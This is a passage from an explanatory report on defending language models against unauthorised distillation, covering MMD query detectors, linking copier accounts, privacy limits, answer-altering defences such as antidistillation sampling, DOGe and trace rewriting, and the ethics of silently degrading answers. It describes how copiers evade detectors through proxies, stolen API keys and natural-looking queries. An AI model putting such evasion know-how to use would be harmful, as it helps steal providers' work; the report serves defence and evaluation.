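The first two sums cover pairs of different queries within the same batch, and the third covers every pair with one query from each batch. The formula therefore adds the average similarity within X to the average similarity within Y and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches. If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, all three averages are about equal, say 0.5, and the result is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 0. If X contains many questions on a narrow subject, its internal average might rise to 0.6 while the other two averages stay at 0.5. The result is then 0.1, even if every question in X looks harmless on its own.

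One honest batch could be unusual by chance, so the detector draws 20 of them, R₁ to R₂₀, and averages the results for the window T:

s(T) = (1/20) Σ MMD²(Rₗ, T)

It flags the window if s(T) exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers compared 1,000 pairs of honest batches and took the value that 95% of the comparisons stayed below. The provider therefore doesn't need examples of copying, which it may not have for a method it has never seen.

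This threshold should give a false positive rate (the share of honest traffic wrongly flagged) of about 5%, but the measured rate was only 0.3%. The rate was lower because the threshold comes from single comparisons, while each window's score averages 20 comparisons and so varies less. With only one honest batch per window, the false positive rate was 5.3%.

### Results on mixed traffic

The researchers tested windows of 1,500 queries on 14 pairs of query sets. Each pair matched queries from one of four copying methods with a set of honest queries. One pair, for example, matched copying queries derived from Wikipedia with honest queries taken from film reviews. To imitate a copier who hides among other customers, the researchers also made windows in which only some of the queries came from copying. The table shows the percentage of windows flagged by MMD and by three older methods that they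 adapted to the same windows.

| Detector | Honest windows | 5% copying | 10% copying | 25% copying | All copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a query lies from the centre of honest traffic, adjusted for how widely that traffic spreads in each direction. It detected more of the windows with 5% copying than MMD did, but flagged one in seven honest windows. MMD detected copying most easily when the queries followed a template or stayed within a specialist field, and less easily when they were sentences derived from Wikipedia that resembled the honest customers' material.

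A small share of copying is much easier to detect in a large window of queries. On five of the pairs, MMD detected 74.4% of 1,500-query windows with 5% copying, but only 1.2% of 100-query windows. Five copying queries among 95 honest ones barely change the averages. Lowering the threshold from the 95th percentile to the 90th raised detection at 5% copying from 74.4% to 83.6% in the 1,500-query windows, but also raised false positives from none to 1.6%.

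Computing time should not be a serious obstacle. One test run took 395.7 seconds for 300 windows, including startup and calibration, or about 1.3 seconds per window. At that speed, 100,000 windows would take about 37 hours on one machine, so two machines could handle them in a day.

Liu, Guo and Dong also tested copiers who try to avoid detection. They modified a method for copying a film-review classifier in two ways, each making it prefer queries closer to honest traffic. When copying queries made up 5% of a window, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one variant and 78% with the other. Detection stayed at 100% once they reached 10% of the window. The modified methods also chose less useful queries, and the student's accuracy fell from 76.4% to about 67%.

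This trade-off is encouraging, but the researchers tested it on only one copying method and one simple task. They acknowledge that a stronger copier could choose from more queries or reword them, and later tests showed that natural-looking queries can escape such detectors. Copiers who forward their own customers' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did, don't have to imitate honest users' queries, so a detector that checks only the text may find nothing unusual.

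### Keeping copiers out of the honest sample

MMD measures how much queries differ from a sample that the provider believes to be honest. If copiers were already active when the provider collected the sample, their queries become part of what the detector treats as normal. Liu, Guo and Dong mixed copying queries into the honest sample to test how much this matters.

| Copying in the honest sample | Honest windows flagged | Windows with 5% copying flagged | Windows with 10% copying flagged |
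|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

When 5% of the queries in the sample come from copying, the detector tends to flag clean windows, which lack the copiers' queries, and to miss windows with 5% copying, which match the sample. Windows that contain only copying remain easy to detect at every level of contamination.

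A provider that starts monitoring now cannot simply use last year's traffic as its honest sample, because the agencies date the first campaigns to late 2024 and that traffic may include copying. Customers whose identity and business the provider has verified are a safer source, provided they use the model for as wide a range of work as everyone else. The provider also has to update the sample, because honest use changes after every new model or product. The researchers recommend controlled updates and regular checks on recent honest traffic, since automatic updates would let a patient copier's queries gradually enter the sample.

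### How many alarms would be right

Even a false positive rate of 0.3% produces many false alarms when nearly all traffic is honest. Suppose a provider checks 100,000 windows a day, which is 150 million queries, and 100 of the windows contain 5% copying. The detector flags

100 × 0.59 = 59 windows with copying

99,900 × 0.003 ≈ 300 honest windows

Only 59 of the 359 flags are right, or about one in six. If a reviewer needs half an hour for each flag, the provider needs more than 22 full-time reviewers, who will spend most of their day on honest customers. Mahalanobis distance would find 11 or 12 more of the copying windows, but it would also raise about 14,200 false alarms, so only one flag in 200 would be right.

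The 0.3% false-alarm rate is uncertain because it comes from about six false alarms in 2,100 windows. The researchers ran the test three times, using 50 honest windows for each of the 14 pairs. In the contamination tests, the uncontaminated sample had a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. At that rate, the provider would get about 1,100 false alarms a day, and one flag in 20 would be correct.

The false-positive rate is also likely to be higher in practice. Each honest test window was drawn at random from the same collection of queries as the honest sample, but a real customer's 1,500 queries are nothing like a random draw from a provider's traffic. If a law firm sends 1,500 questions about leases, its window differs from the average at least as much as a copier's does, and the detector will probably flag it. The provider could compare the firm with other law firms or with its own past use, but a new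 customer has no past use and may have misdescribed its business.

Requiring two flags in a row reduces false alarms if they occur at random. The chance of two false flags in a row is then 0.003 × 0.003, which gives about one false alarm a day in this example. The detector would still catch 0.59 × 0.59, or 35%, of the groups whose traffic stays at 5% copying. But requiring a second flag does little to protect customers whose honest work is unusual, such as the law firm, which will ask about leases again tomorrow.

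The 100 windows in the example contain only 7,500 copying queries, far fewer than a large campaign can send. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million a day, enough to fill 2,000 windows completely, and the detector caught every window filled this way in the tests. If the same queries were spread evenly over all 100,000 windows, they would make up only 2% of each, less than the smallest share the researchers tested. Whether the provider notices a large campaign therefore depends heavily on how it sorts queries into windows.

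A provider should treat a flag as a reason to look at other evidence. Liu, Guo and Dong recommend that a person review cases before the provider punishes anyone, and that customers have a clear way to appeal. The provider could slow service to a flagged group during the review, which would delay an honest customer but not cut it off.

### Linking accounts into groups

The average account in the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February sent 667 exchanges in total, too few to fill a window of 1,500. Moonshot's later pool was even harder to judge by account, because each account sent fewer than six requests a day and would need about nine months to fill one window. Together, the 5,380 accounts filled 20 windows a day.

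Shorter windows only partly solve the problem. In the tests, 100 queries were nearly always enough to detect an account that only copied, but not one that mixed a little copying with other work. Reseller proxies mix their customers' requests in this way. One of Moonshot's accounts would also need 18 days to send 100 queries. The provider therefore has to work out which accounts belong together before it can judge their queries.

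A provider can link accounts by drawing a network in which each account is a point and joining two accounts when they share something that strangers rarely share, such as payment details. A card that pays for 30 accounts joins all of them, and may also connect them with accounts that the provider banned earlier. But Ankura (2026), a consultancy, notes that copiers' accounts often rely on stolen cards, credentials and API keys. Accounts that use different stolen cards have no payment details in common. A stolen API key is worse for the provider, because the queries come from the account of an honest customer whose identity, payments and history are all genuine.

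Timing is harder to disguise, since an operator who wants many answers has to keep the accounts busy. Anthropic interpreted DeepSeek's synchronised traffic as load balancing, in which a central program spreads requests across accounts to get more through. The provider may see one account start when another reaches its limit, or 50 accounts stop within the same few minutes because the program has crashed. If the provider closes ten accounts and ten others take up the same work within the hour, the second ten probably belong to the same operator.

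The third kind of evidence is metadata, the technical details that accompany a request, such as the network address, the software version and the settings. Details differ in how much they prove. Thousands of students may share a university's network address, so it says little about any two of them. A rare combination of software version, settings and misspelt prompt template says much more. A provider can allow for this by giving each shared detail a weight that depends on how many accounts have it:

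weight = log(N / n)

where *N* is the number of all accounts and *n* the number that share the detail. With a million accounts and logarithms to base 10, a detail shared by 10,000 accounts has a weight of 2, and one shared by ten has a weight of 5. The provider joins two accounts once their total weight passes a threshold. It should count closely related details only once, for the same reason that three signs of one overnight agent are not three independent clues. Missing metadata doesn't by itself prove bad intent, since an aggregator may remove it for all its customers.

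Wrongly linking two accounts can do more harm than wrongly flagging one, because the error can extend to every account linked to either. Suppose account A shares a payment card with B, and B shares a network address with C. If the provider accepts every link of this kind, a chain of weak connections can join a proxy to a whole university. The provider can reduce this risk by requiring two different kinds of evidence for each link, such as payment and timing, and by checking whether the members of a group resemble one another before acting against all of them.

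Anthropic says it has built tools to find coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts, along with classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" for query traffic. Its February announcement gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how often these tools link honest customers to a copier.

Linking also takes time, and a small campaign may finish first. A copier who wants only 1,000 well-chosen answers finishes before the first window of 1,500 is full. Monitoring works much better against campaigns that run for weeks, because an alarm on the second day can still prevent most of the copying.

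### Privacy promises and missing logs

Detecting copying in query traffic requires the provider to read what customers write, or at least to process it for a purpose other than answering. Queries can contain medical details, unpublished research and trade secrets. Liu, Guo and Dong warn that monitoring raises privacy concerns unless the provider collects as little data as possible, restricts who can see it and limits how long to keep it. Their detector helps a little because it works from the queries alone.

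Zero data retention makes MMD especially hard to use, because MMD compares many queries that rarely arrive together. The provider would have to store some information from each query without storing its text.

Mathematically, this is possible. MMD² is also the squared distance between two averages. The provider can convert each embedding into a longer list of numbers, called random features, chosen so that

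MMD²(X, Y) ≈ ‖x̄ − ȳ‖²

where x̄ and ȳ are the average lists for the two batches. It then needs only a running total and a count for each account, and can delete the query and its embedding as soon as it has added them in. To examine a group of linked accounts, it adds their totals together. Liu, Guo and Dong did not test this version, and it would lose some precision. A total also reveals something about a customer's work, particularly after only a few queries, so the contract should say whether the provider may keep it.

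Running totals can't replace logs in an investigation because investigators can't search the totals for a newly discovered prompt template. Without logs, a reviewer also can't read the flagged queries to tell whether they came from someone copying the model or a legitimate customer such as a law firm, so false alarms are harder to correct. The provider would have to ask the customer for an explanation or for permission to look at a sample of the queries.

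Running totals could also help detect copying when a developer sells access to its model through a cloud platform that has promised not to share its customers' text, as Amazon Web Services has. The platform could run the detector and report only the scores and totals to the developer. Both companies would have to use the same embedding model and random features, since totals from different ones cannot be added together.

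Someone copying a model has good reason to look for a channel without logs. The provider can reduce this risk by reserving zero retention for organisations whose identity, ownership and line of work it has checked thoroughly, and by setting a volume limit that fits their declared use. Hospitals and law firms could usually pass this check. A new company that wants both complete privacy and millions of answers would first have to build up a record on an account whose logs the provider is allowed to keep.

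## Changing answers so that they teach a copier less

A provider is often too unsure of a detector's flag to ban the account, and a banned copier knows to open new accounts. The provider can instead keep answering but change the answers so that a student model learns less from them. It can use this approach, called response modification, on flagged accounts or on every customer. If it changes everyone's answers, it does not need to identify the copiers, but honest customers get the changed answers too.

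Suppose a customer asks how many pens a shop has left if it buys 12 boxes of 8 pens and 30 of the pens break. An ordinary answer multiplies 12 by 8 to get 96, subtracts 30 and gives 66. A provider might return only "66", summarise the working, or cut long answers short, so that a student model trained on its answers has less to learn from. It can also have a second model reword the working, so that the student can't pick up the teacher's exact way of writing. Another method, which researchers call poisoning, is to put deliberate errors in some answers, such as plausible working that ends at 76, and the student may learn the mistake. The most elaborate methods keep the correct answer but word the working so that training on it makes the student worse at mathematics.

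### DistillGuard's test of nine defences

In March 2026, Jiang compared nine defences based on withholding, rewording and deliberate errors. The teacher was Qwen3-14B and the student Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both from Alibaba. The teacher answered all 10,000 prompts once. Jiang applied each defence to this same set of answers and trained a separate student on each result.

Jiang used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reword the answers at three strengths. To add deliberate errors, Jiang asked the teacher to solve problems but reach the wrong answer, then replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the correct answers with these wrong ones. Of the other three defences, one removed the working and two cut answers off, after 512 and 1,024 tokens respectively.

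Two measures describe the outcome. Distillation effectiveness (DE) is how much of its score the student keeps, and distillation cost (DC) is how much of the teacher's quality its customers lose:

DE = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

DC = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

A DE of 1 means the defence had no effect on the copier, and a DC of 0 means it had no effect on customers. A provider wants both to be low. Jiang measured them on 500 competition maths problems (MATH-500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval+) and 80 conversations that another model graded from 1 to 10 (MT-Bench). The table gives the student's scores, followed by the average DE and DC over the three tests.

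| Defence | Mathematics (%) | Programming (%) | Conversation | Average DE | Average DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | 1.000 | – |
| Light rewording | 66.0 | 92.7 | 8.08 | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Medium rewording | 63.4 | 90.9 | 8.24 | 0.978 | 0.034 |
| Heavy rewording | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 1.012 | 0.070 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6 | 91.5 | 7.84 | 0.979 | 0.017 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6 | 89.0 | 7.75 | 0.962 | 0.052 |
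| 30% wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.980 | 0.098 |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.811 | 0.311 |
| Cut at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.986 | 0.046 |
| Cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4 | 89.0 | 8.11 | 0.985 | 0.014 |

Testing nine defences on three tests gives 27 values of DE. The only clear effect is the drop in mathematics after Jiang removed the working, where DE was 0.463. The other 26 values lie between 0.930 and 1.026, and most of these small differences could be due to chance. For example, the students that scored 93.9% in programming solved only four more tasks than the one trained on unchanged answers.

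Deliberate errors did more harm to customers than to the copier. When 30% of answers were wrong, the teacher's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to about 60%, while the student lost 1.2 points. Of the student's scores, only conversation declined steadily as the share of errors rose. Rewording was even less useful because it left the student's scores almost unchanged. It also lowered the teacher's programming score by 9% to 12%, since the rewriting model sometimes broke working code by renaming variables or rearranging the logic. Jiang concludes that a student learns about equally well from any wording of an answer that stays correct and keeps its information.

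This conclusion may be too strong, because DE has a weakness as a measure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could already do mathematics and write programs before the experiment, and DE counts that existing skill as if the teacher had supplied it. Suppose the student had scored 60% in mathematics before training. Medium rewording, with a score of 63.4% instead of 67.8%, would then have removed more than half of what the student gained:

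(67.8 − 63.4) / (67.8 − 60) = 56%

The DE is still 0.935, which suggests that the defence failed. But Jiang's results table has no scores for the untrained student, so we can't tell how much of the student's performance came from copying. Providers running their own tests should measure the student before training and report the share of its gain that a defence removes.

Jiang also lists several limits. The teacher and student belong to the same family of models, which may make copying easier than between two companies' models. The copier in the test sent each prompt once and trained on whatever came back. A more careful copier could check mathematical answers with a solver and discard the wrong ones, so these defences would probably offer no more protection than the test measured. The same model served as the student and graded the conversations, so it may have favoured answers in its own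 style.

### What hiding the reasoning achieves

In Jiang's test of removed working, the defence removed the explanation from the model's answer. Jiang ran Qwen3-14B with its thinking mode switched off, so there was no separate reasoning trace to hide. A commercial reasoning model usually writes a long trace and then an answer, which may include a short explanation. Hiding the trace doesn't change the answer, so Jiang's result isn't direct evidence that hiding traces works.

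The defence also reduced the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang attributes this to the missing reasoning, but deleting the working from a finished answer shouldn't make a correct result wrong. The removal probably also lost or damaged many of the results. The student may then have learned from thousands of bad answers, which would exaggerate the effect of hiding the reasoning. But a real trace contains far more detail than a short explanation, so hiding it might hurt a copier more. The 31.4% is therefore a poor guide to what a commercial provider would achieve.

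There is other evidence that traces are valuable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) cites a project in which a model trained on only tens of thousands of traces outperformed o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) counts reasoning extraction among the most urgent copying threats. Hiding traces is also one of the few defences that don't depend on recognising the copier.

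Hiding traces makes it harder for customers to check an answer and prevents outside researchers from studying how the model reasons. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) list hidden token probabilities and summarised traces among the unwelcome effects of distillation. They and several other groups have looked for ways to show the trace while making it useless for training.

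### Antidistillation sampling

A language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. Antidistillation sampling changes these probabilities to favour tokens that would harm a student model trained on them. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in.

Let θ be the proxy's parameters and ℓ(θ) its error on a set of, say, mathematics problems. If the proxy takes one training step of size η on a candidate token *x*, its error changes by

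Δ(x) = ℓ(θ + η∇ log p(x; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

A positive Δ means that learning to write *x* makes the proxy worse at mathematics. The provider then draws the next token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(x) / τ + λΔ(x))

Here p_T is the teacher's own probability, τ controls how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that τ is 1 and the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 60% and 40%. If λΔ is 0 for the first token and 0.7 for the second, their weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e^0.7 ≈ 0.81, so the second token now comes up 57% of the time.

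Calculating Δ this way would require a separate training step and a new test for every token in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a word. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They make a second copy of the proxy and shift its parameters slightly in the direction that increases its error, g = ∇ℓ(θ). They then compare the two copies:

Δ̂(x) = [log p(x; θ + εg) − log p(x; θ)] / ε

where ε is a small number. If the damaged copy considers a token more likely than the original does, learning that token pushes a student towards the damage. The comparison gives a value for every candidate token at once, and costs the provider two runs of the small proxy for each token of the answer.

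The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B as the student, so the proxy and the student came from different companies. When the defence was strong enough to lower the teacher's accuracy to 70%, distillation on the teacher's traces left the student worse than before. Making the teacher's choices more random instead gave the same protection only after its accuracy had fallen to 20%.

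The published sample traces show what a customer would read. When the defence left the teacher 82.0% accurate on school word problems, its reasoning about a girl saving for a wallet was clear, apart from a few stray words at the end. At 70.8%, the trace for a question about a painter's sales repeated the word "fiber" and contained a claim that the model's main role was to provide XML-RPC requests, a kind of message between computers, though the solution after the trace was correct. At 28.4%, much of the text was broken words in English and Chinese. The setting that protected the teacher well also produced traces that no customer could use.

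*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports similar nonsense words and loops of repeated tokens. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switched to another language partway through an English question. It uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for a defence that keeps the final answer correct while ruining the reasoning, and argues that accuracy alone can't show whether a defence harms honest customers. A provider that shows traces should therefore have people judge whether the reasoning can be followed.

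### DOGe

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, train the teacher itself to write in a way that is hard to learn from. They change only its last layer, which produces the token scores. Ideally, they would choose the layer's parameters φ to maximise

P_T(φ) − λ·P_S(φ)

where P_T is the teacher's performance and P_S the performance of the best student that someone could train on its answers. Calculating P_S would mean training a new student after every small change to φ. As a substitute, the researchers compare the teacher with existing small models and adjust its last layer to minimise

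L = L_correct − λ·m·D

L_correct is the ordinary training error, which keeps the teacher accurate. *D* measures how far the teacher's token probabilities differ from those the small models would predict. The switch *m* is 1 for tokens in the working and 0 for tokens in the final answer. Training therefore pushes the working, but not the final answer, towards wording that the small models are unlikely to predict.

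This took only 100 training steps. The teacher, again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, gained 1.5 and 0.8 points on two mathematics tests and lost 2.4 and 0.1 points on two tests of everyday reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on the teacher's answers, scored 9.0 to 20.8 points lower than the comparison model on the four tests, and Google's Gemma-3-1B scored 20.4 to 39.0 points lower. The students got worse at everyday reasoning even though the defensive training used only mathematics.

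It is unclear what the comparison model was. The description of the experiment says it was a student trained on the undefended teacher's answers, but the caption of the results chart says it was the student before any distillation. If the description is right, the losses show how much learning the defence prevented, but if the caption is right, the copier ended up with a worse model than it started with, which is a much stronger result.

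The strength λ also has to be chosen carefully. At about a third of the researchers' preferred value, the defence gave only modest protection, and at about three times that value, teacher and student accuracy both fell to near zero. In an example that Li and colleagues consider a success, the teacher's working contains more expressions of doubt and repeats checks it has already made, so a customer who pays per token would pay for the extra checks.

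A provider that changes only one layer can keep a normal and a defensive version of it and use the defensive one only for flagged accounts. However, adjusting the strength of the defence for a particular account requires training another layer. With antidistillation sampling, the provider can adjust the strength for each request by changing λ.

### Trace rewriting

Another approach leaves the teacher unchanged and has a second model edit each trace before the customer sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, state the aim as two conditions:

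Acc(S_clean) − Acc(S_rewritten) > δ

Acc(T) − Acc(T_rewritten) ≤ ε

The student's accuracy should fall by more than a large margin δ when it trains on rewritten traces instead of clean ones. The teacher's accuracy should fall by no more than a small margin ε.

In the simplest version, the researchers told the second model, gpt-oss-120b, to make a trace less useful for training while keeping its meaning. To improve this instruction, they had a language model propose new ones, trained small proxy students on traces rewritten with each, and scored each instruction by how much accuracy those students lost. The language model then used the earlier instructions and their scores to propose better ones. The researchers also tried calculating the most harmful edits, but this worked less well.

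With the best instruction, students scored below 20% on both mathematics tests, a reduction of up to 61.3% compared with clean traces. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones. The rewriting also raised the teacher's accuracy by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other. In the same comparison, antidistillation sampling and DOGe made the teacher considerably less accurate.

A leading provider's customers probably wouldn't see that gain. The teacher had seven billion parameters and the rewriting model had 120 billion, and the improvement came from the larger model correcting the smaller one's mistakes. A company that rewrites the traces of its best model has no better model to do the editing. A weaker editor may introduce errors, as Jiang's did in code, and an equally good one could roughly double the cost of each answer.

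The findings of Jiang and colleagues seem to contradict those of Ma and colleagues, although both teams had a second model rewrite answers while keeping the results correct. The most likely explanation is that Jiang's rewriter only had to vary the wording, while Ma's followed an instruction selected for the damage it did to students. Ma's students were also smaller, with one to three billion parameters, and may have depended more on the teacher for their mathematics. Gentler edits seem to have an intermediate effect. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* removes the model's remarks to itself and puts each conclusion before its reasoning. It reports that this worked against students with up to 32 billion parameters, but Ma and colleagues consider the effect limited.

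The results for all three training-spoiling methods come from teachers of seven or eight billion parameters and students of at most three billion. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and nobody has shown that traces which spoil the training of a small model would do the same to one of that size. The students also learned only by imitation, whereas a company such as Moonshot would follow imitation with reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this extra training can undo the protection.

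### The agencies' advice to change answers silently

The NSA, CISA and FBI made "targeted response changes" one of their three immediate recommendations to American AI companies. Help Net Security lists shallower reasoning, a silent switch to a weaker model, varied answers, correct information reached by a different line of reasoning, and an inconsistent style. The table compares the options with the most similar experiments.

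| Suggested change | Nearest experiment | Effect on the student | Loss to a wrongly flagged customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied wording or style | Jiang's rewording | Average DE of 0.978 to 1.012 | Up to 12% of the programming score |
| A different line of reasoning | Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting | Accuracy up to 61.3% lower | Small if the rewriting model is good enough |
| Less reasoning | Jiang's removal of the working | DE of 0.463 in mathematics, no loss in programming | The means to check an answer, and perhaps accuracy |
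| A weaker model | None of these tests | Depends on the gap between the two models | The better model's lead |

The mildest suggestions, which would harm customers least, also have the weakest evidence. Showing users a different line of reasoning looks more promising, but only if the provider designs it to spoil training, and Ma's results come from small models. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise so that outputs reveal little about any one piece of underlying data. Jiang considers the noise it requires impractically large for generated text.

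The advantage of silently changing the answers instead of banning the account is that the copier keeps paying for an account that no longer supplies what it wants, and may have to recheck everything it has collected. The provider also gains time to find related accounts.

This advantage lasts only until the copier notices, and the agencies themselves say that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures. A large drop in quality is easy to find. Suppose the full model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly and the weaker model 80%. If someone puts *n* questions to each, the standard error of the difference is

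√((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / n) = 0.5 / √n

With 100 questions, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 5 points, so a 10-point gap would usually stand out. A 2-point gap would take about 2,000 questions to detect as clearly, but a model that is only 2 points worse may teach a student almost as well. A provider can avoid this trade-off only with a method that makes answers less useful for training a student without making them less accurate, and so far such methods have often left visible nonsense in the reasoning traces.

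### Wrongly flagged customers and the duty of honesty

Accounts of the advice differ on how sure a provider should be before it acts. The agencies' summary refers to suspected copying. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says the secret changes are meant for requests that a provider has identified as malicious with high confidence. According to Help Net Security, a provider may switch suspects to a weaker model without notice, while secretly altering answers is for confirmed cases.

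The threshold for changing answers matters a great deal. In the earlier example of 100,000 traffic windows a day, the detector flagged 300 honest windows and 59 in which 5% of the queries came from copying. Suppose the provider put deliberate errors into 30% of the answers in every flagged window. The 59 mixed windows contain about 4,400 copying queries and 84,000 honest ones, and the 300 honest windows contain another 450,000. The copier would get about 1,300 wrong answers a day, and honest customers would get about 160,000. If the provider instead changed answers only for a group of linked accounts that did nothing but copy, a much larger share of the wrong answers would go to the copier, and the provider would have much stronger evidence against the group.

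Deliberate errors are the hardest change to justify, because the provider can't know how a customer will use an answer. A wrong dose in a summary for a hospital could injure a patient. Shorter reasoning or a weaker model is less dangerous, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying still can't appeal, because it doesn't know about the decision. It may spend weeks looking for a fault in its own software, whereas a company that loses its account will complain right away.

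A provider that charges for one model and secretly supplies a weaker one misleads the customer, and most people would consider this dishonest even if the small print allows it. The provider also has a financial reason to flag too many accounts, because a weaker model usually costs less to run. Charging flagged accounts the weaker model's price would remove that incentive, but the bill would reveal the switch. The provider could instead refund the difference, with an explanation, once it has cleared a customer.

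Researchers who test models face a particular risk, because benchmarking looks much like copying. If a provider gave them a weaker model without telling them, they could publish results that understate what the real one can do and how dangerous it is. Help Net Security reports that the agencies recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes. This works for evaluators the provider knows, but a university group with an ordinary account would get no warning unless the provider told everyone.

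Anthropic avoids this problem by telling customers when it switches from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, so an honest customer can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere. OpenAI also acted in ways a copier would notice when it shut down the July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

A provider that still wants to change answers silently could do so only for groups of accounts linked by several kinds of evidence, with a person approving each case. It could state in its terms that it may alter answers for suspected copiers, and rule out deliberate errors altogether. It could also set a deadline of, say, seven days to either ban the accounts openly or restore normal service, so that no honest customer would receive worse answers for months because of a mistake nobody had reviewed.

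## Testing the defences against a copier who adapts

A copier who notices something wrong with the answers can clean them, select the best ones or change the training, so a provider needs to test its defences against copiers who do this. Few published tests include such copiers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the tests of antidistillation sampling, DOGe, trace rewriting and DistillGuard's nine defences. It found that all these tests used the same weak copier, who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back, so a defence that passed may still fail against a better copier.

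### A test with two students

A provider or an outside auditor can test a defence in six steps.

1. Describe the copier. Libon and colleagues use three properties: the total number of queries, the number of different prompts, and the features of the API that the copier can use. The first two numbers differ if the copier asks some questions more than once. The description should also name the student model and the skill the provider wants to protect.
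2. Score the student on that skill before any copying.
3. Collect the teacher's answers to a fixed set of prompts, once without the defence and once with it. Train one student on the clean answers and an identical one on the protected answers.
4. Measure capability, fidelity and harm to customers separately. Harm includes wrong answers, unreadable reasoning and slower service.
5. Repeat the test with other copying methods, and several times with each, to see how much the results vary by chance.
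6. Repeat it with a copier who knows that a defence exists. Give the clean answers the same extra treatment, because a better training method might improve any student.

With three copying methods, two sets of answers, two kinds of copier and three repetitions, the provider trains 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 students. At $100 each, the amount the Stanford group paid to fine-tune Alpaca, this costs $3,600. Larger students or reinforcement learning would cost much more.

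The same approach works for query detectors and for provenance signals, which are patterns placed in answers that should show up in a model trained on those answers. The tester also measures how often a query detector correctly identifies copiers and honest customers, or how often a provenance check correctly identifies copied and unrelated models.

In June 2026, Kurmanji and colleagues argued in a position paper that researchers should evaluate copying methods and defences together, within the limits of a real API. According to Liu and colleagues, the paper proposes separate tests for how a copier acquires queries, how it trains on a fixed set of answers, how the provider detects the copying and how the provider intervenes. Separate tests help because a student model can perform badly when the copier asked poor questions, even if the defence did nothing. Kurmanji and colleagues did not run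 these tests in the paper.

### How much the students learned in the lifecycle benchmark

Liu and colleagues carried out many of these tests in their lifecycle benchmark, which covers six copying methods, ten defences and two ways of rewriting protected answers. To compare the copying methods, they used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the teacher and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the student. They measured capability as average accuracy on six tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. They measured fidelity as textual similarity to the teacher on 3,000 other prompts, using a score that can fall slightly below zero.

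Four of the methods were tested with different numbers of queries. SeqKD trains the student directly on the teacher's answers. SODA trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Model Leeching keeps only the extracted answer, and QEDKS expands a few seed questions into many more. The table gives each student's accuracy in percent, with its fidelity in brackets.

| Copying method | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
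|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70 (0.343) | 61.10 (0.337) | 60.54 (0.139) |
| SODA | 60.86 (0.344) | 61.12 (0.338) | 61.44 (0.159) |
| Model Leeching | 61.68 (0.337) | 61.05 (0.073) | 56.30 (−0.009) |
| QEDKS | 59.88 (0.350) | 59.10 (0.349) | 57.69 (0.350) |

With 100 times as many queries, the best improvement was 0.6 points. The results don't show how much of the accuracy came from copying, because neither the paper nor its appendices give the students' scores on these tests before training.

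After 100 queries, the SeqKD student scored 60.70%, which is probably close to its score before copying. SeqKD went through its examples once and adjusted the student after every 32, so 100 examples changed the parameters only three or four times. If this estimate is right, 1,000 queries improved the student by less than half a point, and we can learn little from the benchmark about how much a copier can gain when the teacher is far ahead.

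### Protection depends on the copying method

To test the defences, Liu and colleagues switched to two Alibaba models, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher and Qwen2.5-7B as the student, and used 1,000 queries each time. The table shows the student's average accuracy (%) after training on clean answers and on answers altered by three defences.

| Copying method | Clean answers | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
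|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62 | 56.79 | 56.55 | 57.28 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | 59.83 | 63.77 | 62.56 |
| SODA | 57.68 | 58.26 | 57.48 | 57.09 |

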